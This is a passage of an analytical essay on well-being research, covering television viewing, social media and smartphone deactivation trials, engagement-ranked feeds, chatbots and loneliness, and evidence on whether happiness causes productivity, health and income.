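Frey and colleagues measured satisfaction with life as a whole instead of a single good, using 0-to-10 ratings that 42,021 people in 22 European countries gave in 2002 and 2003. After adjustments for income, age, marriage, work and other circumstances, people who watched more than two and a half hours of television on a weekday rated their lives 0.18 points lower than people who watched less than half an hour. That gap is about a third as large as the one between married people and people who had never married and had no partner.

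Frey and colleagues propose that people who watch television for hours have a self-control problem, whereas standard economics implies that they prefer watching to the alternatives. Television is enjoyable at once and takes almost no effort to start, but its harms, such as tiredness and neglected friends, come later. Suppose that an extra hour gives a person 5 units of enjoyment that evening and takes away 8 the next day, and that she gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate. When she plans her evening the day before, both figures lie in the future, so she compares 2.5 with 4 and decides to go to bed. When the evening comes, she compares 5 with 4 and keeps watching. This can happen every night, even if she regrets it each morning.

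Some evidence fits this account. Frey and colleagues cite a finding that 40% of American adults and 70% of teenagers say they watch too much, and mention people who put an uncomfortable chair in front of the set to limit their viewing. The harm also seems to fall on the people with the least time to spare. Among employees who controlled their own working hours, those who watched for half an hour or more were 0.33 to 0.38 points less satisfied than the lightest viewers. Among employees with fixed hours, the gaps were 0.04 to 0.14 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and among retired and unemployed people there was no visible gap. On this reading, retired people are less affected because they have spare time and give up little when they watch.

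Unhappy people might watch more television because they are unhappy. Frey and colleagues acknowledged this and knew of no natural experiment that could settle it. They doubted that reverse causation could explain their result, because they saw no reason why it would apply only to busy people. One possible reason is that long viewing is unusual among busy people, so it could be a sign that something had already gone wrong in their lives. Only 19% of managers and the self-employed watched for more than two and a half hours. Almost half of the retired and unemployed group did, so we can infer little about any of them from long viewing.

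Benesch, Frey and Stutzer (2010), in *TV Channels, Self-Control and Happiness*, later found that heavy viewers were less satisfied with their lives when they had access to more channels. This again suggests a self-control problem, but people partly choose how many channels they get.

### Commercial television in West Germany

In *Television, health, and happiness* (2026), Chadi and Hoffmann found the missing natural experiment in West Germany, where commercial channels arrived in the late 1980s. Cable was slow to spread, and only a few public transmitters happened to have a spare frequency, so people with an ordinary aerial could receive the new channels in some regions but not in others. A long-running survey was already following thousands of people in both kinds of region.

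People who could receive the new channels watched more television. Chadi and Hoffmann found no harm to their health, even over several years, and their life satisfaction rose. This held for relatively heavy viewers too. In the same data, viewing and well-being had the usual negative correlation, which Chadi and Hoffmann attribute to unhappy and unhealthy people choosing to watch more.

The activities that television displaced help explain why the German results differ from those in Java. The Germans cut back on housework, which isn't usually counted as a welfare good because it is valuable only for the clean home or cooked meal it produces. Chadi and Hoffmann consider whether doing less of it helped make people happier.

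This is better evidence on cause than the European survey, because it follows the same people before and after a change they didn't choose. It counts against the view that viewing generally makes people less satisfied, but it doesn't rule out self-control problems at higher levels of viewing. The Germans started from a few hours a day, and Chadi and Hoffmann note that these viewers may not yet have reached the amount that was best for them.

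Television can also affect health without displacing other activities. Bernini and Hartmann found in *The Effect of West German Television on Smoking and Health* that East German women who could receive West German broadcasts were 10.7 percentage points more likely to smoke. Men showed no measurable effect. Smoking takes little time from other activities, and men's time was equally limited, so the cause was presumably what the women saw on television.

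### How far viewing went

The evidence that television reduced other goods is strongest for social contact in organized groups. Children's sleep and play probably fell too. Test scores did not fall on average, and neither did health or life satisfaction in West Germany.

All of this evidence concerns increases in viewing, often of minutes a day, and nobody in these studies was maximizing it. Olken's estimates imply that each added minute a day lowers the number of types of group activity by 0.30%. They come from differences of about 14 minutes, so they are weak evidence about a life spent entirely in front of a screen, though at the same rate five more hours a day would remove 90% of those types.

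Maximizing television would also be a poor way to maximize pleasure. When researchers asked people at random moments how they felt, television ranked about the same as working and idling, and clearly below eating, sport, sex and time with other people. These are averages, and a fourth hour with friends may be less fun than the first. Still, someone who wanted to maximize pleasure would have a reason to stop watching well before television replaced their evenings with friends.

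## Social media, sleep and time with other people

Unlike a television channel, which sends every viewer the same programs, a social media feed picks posts for each user and adjusts to what that user does next. The feed therefore comes closer than television to maximizing something. The evidence on social media is also better, because since 2018 researchers have paid thousands of randomly chosen people to give it up for weeks at a time.

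### What a feed maximizes

Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok rank posts largely by *engagement*, meaning the likes, comments, shares and viewing time they expect each post to get. The software estimates how likely a user is to take each action, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. In 2023, Twitter published some of its weights, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. With those two weights, a friend's holiday photo with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.285. An infuriating political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.835, so it appears first.

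No theory of well-being counts a click as a good. The best defense of engagement is that people click on what they want, so their choices roughly measure satisfied desire. But users can choose only among the posts they see, and a reply counts just as much if the user regrets it a minute later. A summative desire theorist who counted every passing urge might accept this measure, but a global desire theorist would ask how the person wants to spend their evenings in general, which the ranking does not measure.

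Engagement can rise because posts get better, without taking up more of people's time, or because people stay longer. In the second case, the platform resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a platform that counted engagement but left out community well-being.

### Giving up Facebook before the 2018 midterms

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group of American users to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

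They also knew less about the news, by about 0.19 standard deviations, though they became less politically polarized. Facebook had therefore been slightly lowering their happiness while adding to their knowledge. A hedonist would count leaving as a small gain, but an objective-list theorist would weigh the happiness and the time with friends against the lost knowledge, and might reasonably decide that the answer depends on what knowing the news was good for.

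### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

A later and much larger trial took place before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with the academics but could not block the results.

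The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks off the platform. Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

Leaving Facebook raised the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram raised it by 0.041. The Instagram result is less certain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. On the original five-point scale, the average improvement in happiness, depression or anxiety was 0.038 points, equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes" while nobody else changed their answer.

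About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track how long they spent in each app on their phones. People who left Facebook used its app for 37 fewer minutes a day but cut their total phone use by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day, and their total phone use hardly changed. The rest of the freed time went to other apps, such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, a few minutes to each.

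The 2018 trial found a larger shift to offline life, but it relied on self-reports. If the phone records are right, giving up Instagram did not give people more time with friends, so any improvement in their mood probably came from the difference between Instagram and the apps that replaced it. Mood can therefore fall as use of an app rises even when the app takes no time from friends or sleep. But the records cover only phone use and do not include whether people were alone or with a friend while using an app.

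The effects on knowledge were also smaller than in 2018. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) found that leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of political knowledge, although it seemed to reduce knowledge of general news.

Less than 1% of the people Meta invited finished the trial, and all of them were willing to leave a platform for $25 a week. People who value a platform most would have asked for more, so the trial probably missed those for whom leaving would be worst.

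### Two weeks without mobile internet

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users, with an average age of 32, who agreed to install software that blocked all internet access on their phones, not just one app, for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group started at once, and the other started two weeks later.

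Daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161 in the first group, but by only 14 minutes in the group still waiting. The first group's well-being, mental health and scores on a five-minute attention test improved, while the waiting group showed no significant change on any of these. When the waiting group's turn came, it improved by similar amounts. Participants reported spending more time socializing in person, exercising, being in nature, reading and pursuing hobbies, and less time watching videos or reading the news. They also felt more connected to other people.

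Here the freed time went to goods that most theories care about, whereas in the Instagram trial it went to other apps. The obvious reason is that nobody here could switch to TikTok, while someone who gives up only one app still has many close substitutes on their phone.

Castelo and colleagues highlight that 91% of participants improved on at least one of the three main outcomes. That figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because many people improve by chance. While the waiting group was still using its phones normally, 47% improved on well-being, 52% on mental health and 46% on attention. If these outcomes were independent, about 86% of people would improve on at least one without treatment. They aren't independent, so the true figure is somewhat lower. The comparison between the groups is better evidence. In the first two weeks, 75% of the first group improved on well-being, against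 47% of the waiting group.

The participants also knew what the study was about, and 83% said at the start that they were motivated to use their phones less. People who hope a change will make them happier may report that it did. The attention test is harder to influence this way, but attention improved only about half as much as well-being. A third of the participants dropped out before the last survey, and those who stayed had started with better mental health.

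### How steep the trade-off is

The trials measured well-being in slightly different ways, but dividing each gain by the time people gave up puts them on roughly the same scale. Castelo and colleagues divide their effects by how much individuals' changes varied, which makes the effects look larger than those in the other trials. Their group averages imply that well-being rose by about 0.27 of an ordinary standard deviation more in the blocked group than in the waiting group, and screen time fell by 139 minutes more.

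| What people gave up | Cut in daily use | Gain in well-being (standard deviations) | Gain per daily hour given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 60 minutes | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 37 minutes | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 20 minutes | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| All mobile internet | 139 minutes | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The last column is surprisingly steady, at around a tenth of a standard deviation per hour of daily use. Some of that consistency must be luck, since the people who left Instagram moved to other apps while the people without mobile internet spent more time offline. Still, the trade-off is small in all the trials. In the 2020 sample, Republicans reported an emotional state 0.48 standard deviations better than Democrats did. At the rate in the table, it would take about five hours of daily use to make a difference that large.

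A slope that is shallow on average could still be steep for the heaviest users, as it was for the person with ten free hours who spent nearly all of them on amusement. There was no sign of this in the 2020 trial, where leaving the platform helped people with above-average use about as much as those with below-average use, even though the heavier users gave up more time. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some steepening, and the effects of taking people off a platform may not show what would happen if a platform added three more hours of use.

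Averages can also hide differences between groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram raised the index by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the estimate for any other group. Allcott and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so the result needs confirmation, but it fits a long-standing worry about Instagram and young women.

### Sleep and exercise

Most people spend more time sleeping than doing anything else, and they will give up some of that sleep if they have something to do at midnight. In *Broadband Internet, Digital Temptations, and Sleep*, Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2017) studied the spread of fast internet in Germany between 2008 and 2012. Comparing people with and without broadband would be misleading, because those who pay for it may already stay up later.

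They solved this by using the old telephone network. Broadband over copper wires gets much more expensive to supply when a home is more than 4.2 kilometers from the local exchange, and engineers had chosen the exchange sites long before anyone wanted fast internet. Parts of East Germany had also installed a modern type of line after reunification that turned out not to work with the new technology. These circumstances made some households less likely to have broadband for reasons largely unrelated to their sleeping habits.

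Using survey data on 24,680 people, Billari and colleagues estimate that broadband cut sleep by 25 minutes on weekdays, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50 minutes. They found no significant effect at weekends, probably because people with broadband went to bed later and could sleep in only when they didn't have to get up for work. In the journal version, Billari, Giuntella and Stella (2018) reported that people with work or family constraints on their time accounted for the results. In the European television data, too, long viewing was associated with lower satisfaction mainly among busy people.

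For adults aged 18 to 30, the estimated loss was 70 minutes. I would not put much weight on a number that large, because it fits poorly with the other evidence in the same paper.

 

That evidence comes from time diaries that 5,587 German adults kept in 2012 and 2013. For every ten minutes people spent on computer games between 9 p.m. and midnight, they slept about 2.5 minutes less, compared with 1.7 minutes less for computers and smartphones and 0.8 for television. Among 18-to-30-year-olds, however, evening phone and computer use had no clear link with sleep. The diaries can't establish causes, since people who can't sleep may reach for a phone, but a loss of 70 minutes in that age group should have been visible in them.

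Effects are smaller in newer trials. Blocking mobile internet increased sleep, but by much less than it increased time offline. Pieh, Humer and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone screen time reduction improves mental health*, randomly assigned 111 students to keep phone use under two hours a day for three weeks or to carry on as usual. The students who cut back reported better sleep, less stress and fewer depressive symptoms. These effects were small to medium, and the students' screen time rose again soon after the trial ended.

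The evidence on exercise is more limited. In the mobile internet trial, exercise was one of several offline activities combined into a single score. Brailovskaia, Ströse and colleagues (2020), in *Less Facebook Use – More Well-being and a Healthier Lifestyle?*, asked people to use Facebook for 20 minutes less each day for two weeks. Participants became more physically active than a comparison group and smoked less. All of these findings are self-reported, and people who have just agreed to improve one habit may also improve another, or say they have.

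### Moderate use

Some researchers think that ordinary amounts of use do little or no harm. In *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2017) surveyed about 120,000 English 15-year-olds and found that well-being rose slightly with smartphone use up to about two hours on a weekday and fell beyond that. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analyzed three large surveys and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

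These surveys can't reliably show what social media use causes, because they aren't experiments. Allcott and colleagues checked what they would have concluded without an experiment, by comparing heavier and lighter users or by following the same people over time. Both methods gave wrong answers, sometimes in the wrong direction, and the errors had no pattern that would allow a correction. A tiny correlation is therefore poor evidence that use is harmless, and a larger one would be poor evidence of harm.

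*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier* reports an experiment that better supports moderation. The week-long German trial assigned people to give up their smartphones, use them for an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Giving up the phone and cutting back both raised life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety, but four months later the gains were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut back. If that is right, the first hour of daily use may be worth keeping, or at least less worth avoiding than later hours. The trial relied on people's own estimates of their phone use, which are known to be unreliable.

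Early trials may also have overestimated the harm from social media. In seven earlier experiments, staying off it for at least a week produced an average gain of 0.11 standard deviations, nearly twice the 2020 Facebook estimate. Individual results ranged from 0.02 in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 in a trial of 140, and small trials often produce extreme results by chance.

### Use that people themselves call excessive

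Half of American smartphone users, and four in five of those under 30, worry that they use their phones too much. This suggests that many people use these apps more than they want to, so a desire theorist has less reason to treat the small loss of mood as something they accepted.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure how much of this use is a mistake by people's own standards. They studied about 2,000 American adults, using software that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid one group to cut back for three weeks. That group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day during those weeks, then 19 and 12 fewer minutes a day in the next two three-week periods, after the payments ended. Use is therefore partly a habit, in that using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow.

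Another group got a feature that let them set daily limits. People used it, and it cut their time on the apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This suggests that they had self-control problems, since someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to want a limit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use. By that estimate, people spend about 45% more time on these apps than they would if they could stick to their plans.

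The estimate depends on the model, and the volunteers may have been unusually worried about their phones. Still, results from other trials are consistent with it. After the 2018 trial, people who had left Facebook for a month used it less and valued it less than before. In the trial that blocked mobile internet, all 467 participants had agreed to the block and most wanted to cut down, but only 266 set it up, and only 119 kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Their pay didn't depend on using the block.

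A platform that ranks by engagement counts an hour the user planned to spend on it the same as an hour they meant to spend asleep. Some television viewers also stayed up later than they planned, but their sets did not use that viewing to predict which programs would keep them up.

### Apps that users would pay to see removed

People can also use an app by choice, with no lapse of self-control, and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students' answers could have real consequences. On average, they wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if everybody else stayed. By the usual reasoning in economics, the apps are worth a good deal to them.

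The researchers then asked students about a case in which others at their college would leave too. The average student would pay $28 for this to happen with TikTok and $10 with Instagram.

The two answers are consistent if being the only one without the app is worse than having it. If we set the value of life with nobody on TikTok at $0 for the average student, life with everyone on it is worth −$28 to her, and life as the only person who has left is worth about −$87. A student who can decide only for herself therefore stays, and so does everyone else. A college of such students is not on the Pareto frontier, because all of them would be better off if they left together. Real students differ, and some would lose if the app disappeared.

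If engagement is used to measure what people want, this is a more serious problem than weak self-control. The students' choices are sensible, and limiting their own screen time would not help. They want other people to behave differently, and nothing they do inside the app can express that.

The deactivation trials may understate the harm a platform does, because participants left one at a time while their friends stayed. Facebook's original spread gives some idea of the effect on whole groups, because it reached American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the 2020 estimate for an individual leaving. But the students were younger than the average participant in the 2020 trial, and Facebook then had no news feed, so the difference could have other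 causes.

Australia has gone furthest in making people leave social media together. Since December 10, 2025, its law has required the largest platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator said the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures compliance, not children's sleep, mood or time with friends. The law's effects could be larger than those in the trials, since a child who leaves with her classmates does not miss what they post. They could be smaller, because the law leaves out messaging services and many online games, and the 2020 phone records suggest that much of the freed time would go to other apps.

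### Chatbots and loneliness

Conversation with a chatbot is a closer substitute for time with people than a feed is, and the randomized evidence on it is recent and mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants decided how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more, and no group went without a chatbot. In De Freitas and colleagues' *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. That study measured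 how people felt over a week at most, which is too short to show whether they went on to see less of their friends.

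## What happier people go on to gain, and whether happiness causes it

In the trials of phones and social media, people's happiness rose or fell when they changed how they spent their time. Happiness may also have effects of its own. If it helps people make friends, work better and avoid illness, then someone who pursues happiness will also gain friendship, achievement and health, at least up to a point.

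Lyubomirsky, King and Diener (2005) make the best-known case for this in *The Benefits of Frequent Positive Affect*. They pooled 225 papers covering more than 275,000 people and argued that happiness brings success as well as resulting from it, and that psychologists had been too quick to assume only the latter. By happiness they mean frequent positive emotion. Happy people in this sense feel mildly or moderately good most of the time and don't often feel intense joy, so the review provides little evidence about extreme pleasure.

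### Three kinds of evidence

Lyubomirsky and colleagues sorted the studies by how much they can show about causes. Cross-sectional studies measure happiness and another good at the same time. Longitudinal studies measure happiness first and the other good months or years later. In experiments, researchers put randomly chosen people in a good mood and observe what they do next. They knew of no study that had run the best test, which would be to make people happier for years and then count their friends and illnesses.

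The table gives average correlations with happiness or a good mood. The first figure in each cell counts every sample equally, and the second gives larger samples more weight.

| Outcome | Cross-sectional | Longitudinal | Experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work life | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.05 | none |
| Social relationships | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.19 | none |
| Health | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.09 | none |
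| Sociability and activity | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.51 / 0.49 |
| Physical well-being and coping | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.38 / 0.34 |

In the longitudinal studies of work, the average correlation between happiness and later success falls from 0.24 to 0.05 when larger samples count for more. With equal numbers of happy and unhappy workers, the correlation would be 0.24 if 62% of the happy workers and 38% of the unhappy ones succeeded. It would be 0.05 if the figures were 52.5% and 47.5%. In one study of 44 employees, well-being had a correlation of 0.47 with supervisors' ratings three and a half years later. In another, of 7,882 former college students, cheerfulness had a correlation of 0.03 with income 19 years later.

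Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and only 11 of the 225 papers were unpublished or dissertations, so the small studies probably exaggerate the effect. The small and large studies also measured different things. A supervisor may rate a cheerful employee highly partly because cheerful people are pleasant to work with, but a salary is harder to influence that way. Some of the large studies also adjusted for other causes of success, which lowers the correlation.

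The experiments do establish cause, but only for behavior that tends to go with success, usually measured within minutes, and not for marriage, a career or a longer life. People who had just found a dime, for example, were more willing to help someone, and people in a good mood were more interested in spending time with friends. Many of the experiments compared a good mood with a bad one, so they can't show whether happiness helped or sadness hurt. Three of the studies on immunity compared the same people before and after they heard or saw something funny, so the passage of time or the testing itself may have changed the results.

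Each kind of evidence therefore has a weakness that another kind makes up for, and Lyubomirsky and colleagues rely on the agreement among them. That is reasonable for sociability, where the experiments find a large effect and the longitudinal figures stay high after weighting. It is much less convincing for income, where there are no experiments and the large studies find almost nothing.

### How a good mood could build other goods

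The reviewers' explanation draws on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's *broaden-and-build* theory. Fear and anger narrow a person's attention to an immediate threat. Positive emotion signals that no threat is near and things are going well, so it is a good time to explore, play, meet people, learn something or rest. These activities build skills, friendships and strength that last after the mood has passed.

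Suppose the biology teacher is in high spirits after choir, stays for a drink, and becomes friends with one of the altos. A year later, long after the good mood has passed, the teacher's father dies, and the alto drives her to the hospital and the funeral. According to the theory, happy people should therefore cope better than others even on bad days. The theory also explains the emphasis on frequency, since each good mood is another chance to build something, while a single ecstatic evening is only one.

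In 2005, no one knew how much of the benefit comes from a person's mood at the time and how much from friendships and skills built up earlier, because hardly anyone had tried to separate the two. Lyubomirsky and colleagues suspected that both matter.

They also asked what stops happiness and success from feeding each other without end. The influence does seem to run both ways. In one large survey, happier people went on to volunteer for more hours, and people who volunteered more became happier, though the correlation between earlier happiness and later volunteering was only about 0.04. Suppose that one unit of happiness adds $a$ units of friendship and one unit of friendship adds $b$ units of happiness. An initial gain of one unit of happiness then grows to

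$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - ab}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.2, about the size of the correlations in the table, the total is 1.04, so the spiral adds only 4% to the original gain. The gains would grow without limit only if $ab$ reached 1. Effects of the size researchers have found can make happiness and friendship rise together, but they can't turn a small improvement in mood into a large change in someone's life.

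### Paid work in a better mood

Economists have since run stricter tests. In three kinds of experiment, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, cheered up randomly chosen people and then paid them for each set of two-digit numbers they added up. Some people watched a ten-minute clip of stand-up comedy, while others got free fruit, chocolate and drinks. According to The Conversation's *Happy people work harder (especially if they get chocolate)*, the control group watched a placebo video and got nothing. The happier people were about 12% more productive. An earlier working paper, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2009), reported that they produced more with no change in the quality of each piece, which points to greater effort.

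In a fourth study, people who had recently had a death or serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive. Gratitude to the experimenters might explain why people worked harder after free chocolate, but it can't explain this result. However, grief also disturbs sleep and concentration, so the study does not isolate the effect of mood.

These experiments lasted about an hour. In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2024) sent weekly happiness surveys to all the telesales workers at British Telecom for six months and linked the answers to sales records. In an earlier version of the paper, Bellet and colleagues reported that workers made about 13% more sales in weeks when they said they were happy.

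That figure alone is weak evidence that happiness raises sales, because good sales can also improve a worker's mood. To isolate the effect of mood, Bellet and colleagues used the weather workers could see from their desks, which should change mood without directly changing sales. The 11 call centers differed in how much of the outdoors was visible from inside. If gloomy weather reduced sales by keeping customers away from the phone, the effect should not depend on a call center's windows, but if it worked through workers' mood, it should be largest where they could see the weather. Using these differences, Bellet and colleagues found a strong causal effect of happiness on sales.

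Productivity leads to income and achievement, and although it is not itself a welfare good, an objective-list theorist may count achievement as one. The two studies make it likely that ordinary improvements in mood make people more productive, at least in jobs that reward effort and friendliness. Neither shows what happens to the work of people who are already very happy.

### Colds and death

The best evidence on health comes from a study in which Sheldon Cohen and colleagues measured how often 334 healthy volunteers typically felt positive emotions, then gave them all the same cold virus. Lyubomirsky and colleagues report that those who felt positive emotions often were less likely to develop a cold, with a correlation of −0.14. A correlation of that size would result if 43% of the happier half and 57% of the other half fell ill. How often people felt negative emotions made no difference.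 A second study by Cohen's group in 2006, which used either a cold or a flu virus, had a similar result.

Because the researchers controlled exposure to the virus, happy people's habits, such as avoiding crowds or washing their hands, can't explain the difference. But they didn't control how happy the volunteers were, so those with more positive emotion may have had stronger immune systems for some other reason, such as better sleep or better health in childhood.

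The evidence on whether happier people live longer is more mixed. In a study of 180 nuns, those who had expressed more positive emotion in writing when they were young lived longer (the correlation with mortality was −0.31). But in a study of gifted children that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in the 1920s, those at the 75th percentile for cheerfulness, as rated by parents and teachers, were 21% more likely to die at any given time than those at the 25th. As adults, the cheerful children drank and smoked more and took up riskier hobbies. Nuns have few opportunities to do these things, which could explain why the results differ.

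*Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?* (Liu, Floud and colleagues, 2016), a far larger British study, followed about 720,000 middle-aged women for ten years, during which more than 30,000 died. Unhappy women had higher death rates, but they had also been in worse health at the start. After adjustment for health, smoking and social circumstances, their death rate was 0.98 times that of the happiest women, and the upper end of the margin of error was only about 1% above the happiest women's rate.

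Poor health could produce the raw difference even if happiness had no effect on survival. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 happy women and 400 of every 1,000 unhappy women start with poor health, and that 20% of women in poor health and 3% of the others die within ten years. Then 47 of every 1,000 happy women and 98 of every 1,000 unhappy women die.

The dispute is over why the unhappy women were ill. Liu and colleagues were right to adjust for illness if it made the women unhappy, but if years of unhappiness had damaged their health or led them to smoke, adjusting for health and smoking removed part of the effect they were looking for. They also adjusted for the women's own ratings of their health, and people in a good mood rate their health more favorably, a bias that Lyubomirsky and colleagues acknowledge in their own evidence. The study therefore makes it very unlikely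 that being unhappy in late middle age shortens the lives of women who are otherwise alike, but it doesn't show whether a happier life from childhood onward would have left them healthier at 60.

Genetic data provide another way to test whether happiness protects the heart. People inherit variants that make them slightly more or less likely to be happy, and illness can't change those variants later. If happiness is protective, people with more of the variants that favor it should have healthier hearts. Wootton, Lawn and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the causal effects between subjective wellbeing and cardiometabolic health*, found little sign of this, but did find that higher body weight reduced well-being. The known variants account for only a tiny part of the differences in happiness between people, so the method could easily miss a small benefit.

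### The top of the scale

A correlation of 0.2 describes the whole range of happiness, so the benefits could stop or reverse near the top without changing it much. Oishi, Diener (also an author of the 2005 review) and Lucas looked at that part of the range in *The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (2007).

They expected the happiest people to do best in love but worse at work. Someone who is completely satisfied has little reason to retrain or look for a better job. In a Swiss study, dissatisfied workers were more likely to change jobs, and those who did ended up more satisfied. In love, contentment helps because a contented spouse is less likely to look for another partner.

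Their largest source was the World Values Survey, in which 118,519 people in 96 countries and regions rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the results for men, and the results for women are similar. Income is measured as a position from 1 to 10 within the person's country, and education on a ten-step scale.

| Life satisfaction | Income | Education | Political actions taken | Kinds of volunteer work | In a stable relationship |
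|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 3.90 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 68% |
| 6 | 4.65 | 4.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 67% |
| 8 | 5.37 | 4.82 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 73% |
| 9 | 5.58 | 4.79 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 76% |
| 10 | 4.88 | 4.22 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 76% |

Income, education and political activity peak at 8 or 9 and then drop. Relationships don't drop, and volunteering is highest at 10, which Oishi and colleagues had not predicted. To test the drop, they fitted the equation

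$$y = a + bS + cD,$$

where $S$ is life satisfaction and $D$ is 1 for people who answered 10 and 0 for everyone else. If the benefits of happiness continued in a straight line, $c$ would be zero. It was −0.92 for income and −0.78 for education, so the most satisfied people were almost a full step below the line on both scales. For relationships it was −0.01, too small to distinguish from zero, and for volunteering it was +0.20.

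Even so, the most satisfied men had higher incomes than men who answered 6 or below, but they had less education than men who answered 4.

### Who answers 10

Men's education rises by 0.60 steps between 3 and 9 on the satisfaction scale, then falls by 0.57 between 9 and 10. It is hard to believe that a little extra contentment would undo nearly all of that gain. The alternative is that many people who answer 10 are a different kind of person, one who would also give extreme answers to other questions.

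The survey contains some support for this. More men answered 10 than 9, and more answered 1 than 2, as you would expect if some people simply prefer the ends of a scale. Volunteering is most common among the most satisfied men, but the least satisfied men come second, ahead of those who answered 2 to 9. Dissatisfaction and perfect satisfaction are unlikely to have the same effect on volunteering, and a habit of ticking extreme or numerous boxes would explain both high rates.

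Random mistakes in answering can't explain the drop. If people misreported their satisfaction by chance, some who belonged at 8 or 9 would answer 10, which would flatten the curve at the top but not turn it downward. A drop requires the people who answer 10 to differ systematically from the others. Country could also matter, because Oishi and colleagues pooled people from very different school systems. If people in countries with less schooling were more likely to answer 10, education would dip at the top even if the happiest people in every country were the best educated. This is less of a problem for income, because the survey ranked people's incomes within their own country.

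Tail divergence would not produce this pattern either, because average income would still keep rising with happiness.

Oishi and colleagues had other data that avoid some of these problems. At the University of Illinois, 193 students reported their emotions every day for about seven weeks, so their happiness scores didn't depend on one answer. The happiest 25 had an average grade of 3.8 out of 5, against 4.1 for the 42 next happiest. The happiest group also had more close friends and spent more time dating, around 40 minutes a day. Their social lives may have taken time from their studying, as Lyubomirsky and colleagues suspected when they wrote that extremely happy people might be too sociable to perform at their best. The gap in grades is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

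The best evidence on timing comes from people who started at mostly elite American colleges in 1976 and rated their own cheerfulness compared with others their age. In 1995, those who had put themselves in the top 10% earned an average of $62,681. This was about 5% less than the $66,144 earned by those who had rated themselves only above average, but $8,363 more than the $54,318 earned by those in the bottom 10%. Among students from rich families, the most cheerful earned the most. Oishi and colleagues suggest that optimism helps people in favorable circumstances, but in harsh ones it may leave them content with things they ought to change.

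An Australian study followed people from age 18. Those who were very satisfied at 18 went on to get less education than the moderately satisfied, and by 33 they had been with their partners for longer. Both may result from a single choice, since people who leave school early often settle down early too. The very satisfied also had lower incomes at 33, but the difference was not statistically significant.

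A small drop in education and income among the very happiest people is plausible, though the survey of 96 countries probably exaggerates it. If the drop is real, it resembles the mild trade-off in the invented table of goods A and B, where B falls from its peak but stays above its starting point. Biswas-Diener and Wiese (2018), in *Optimal Levels of Happiness*, also caution that happiness may have an optimal level.

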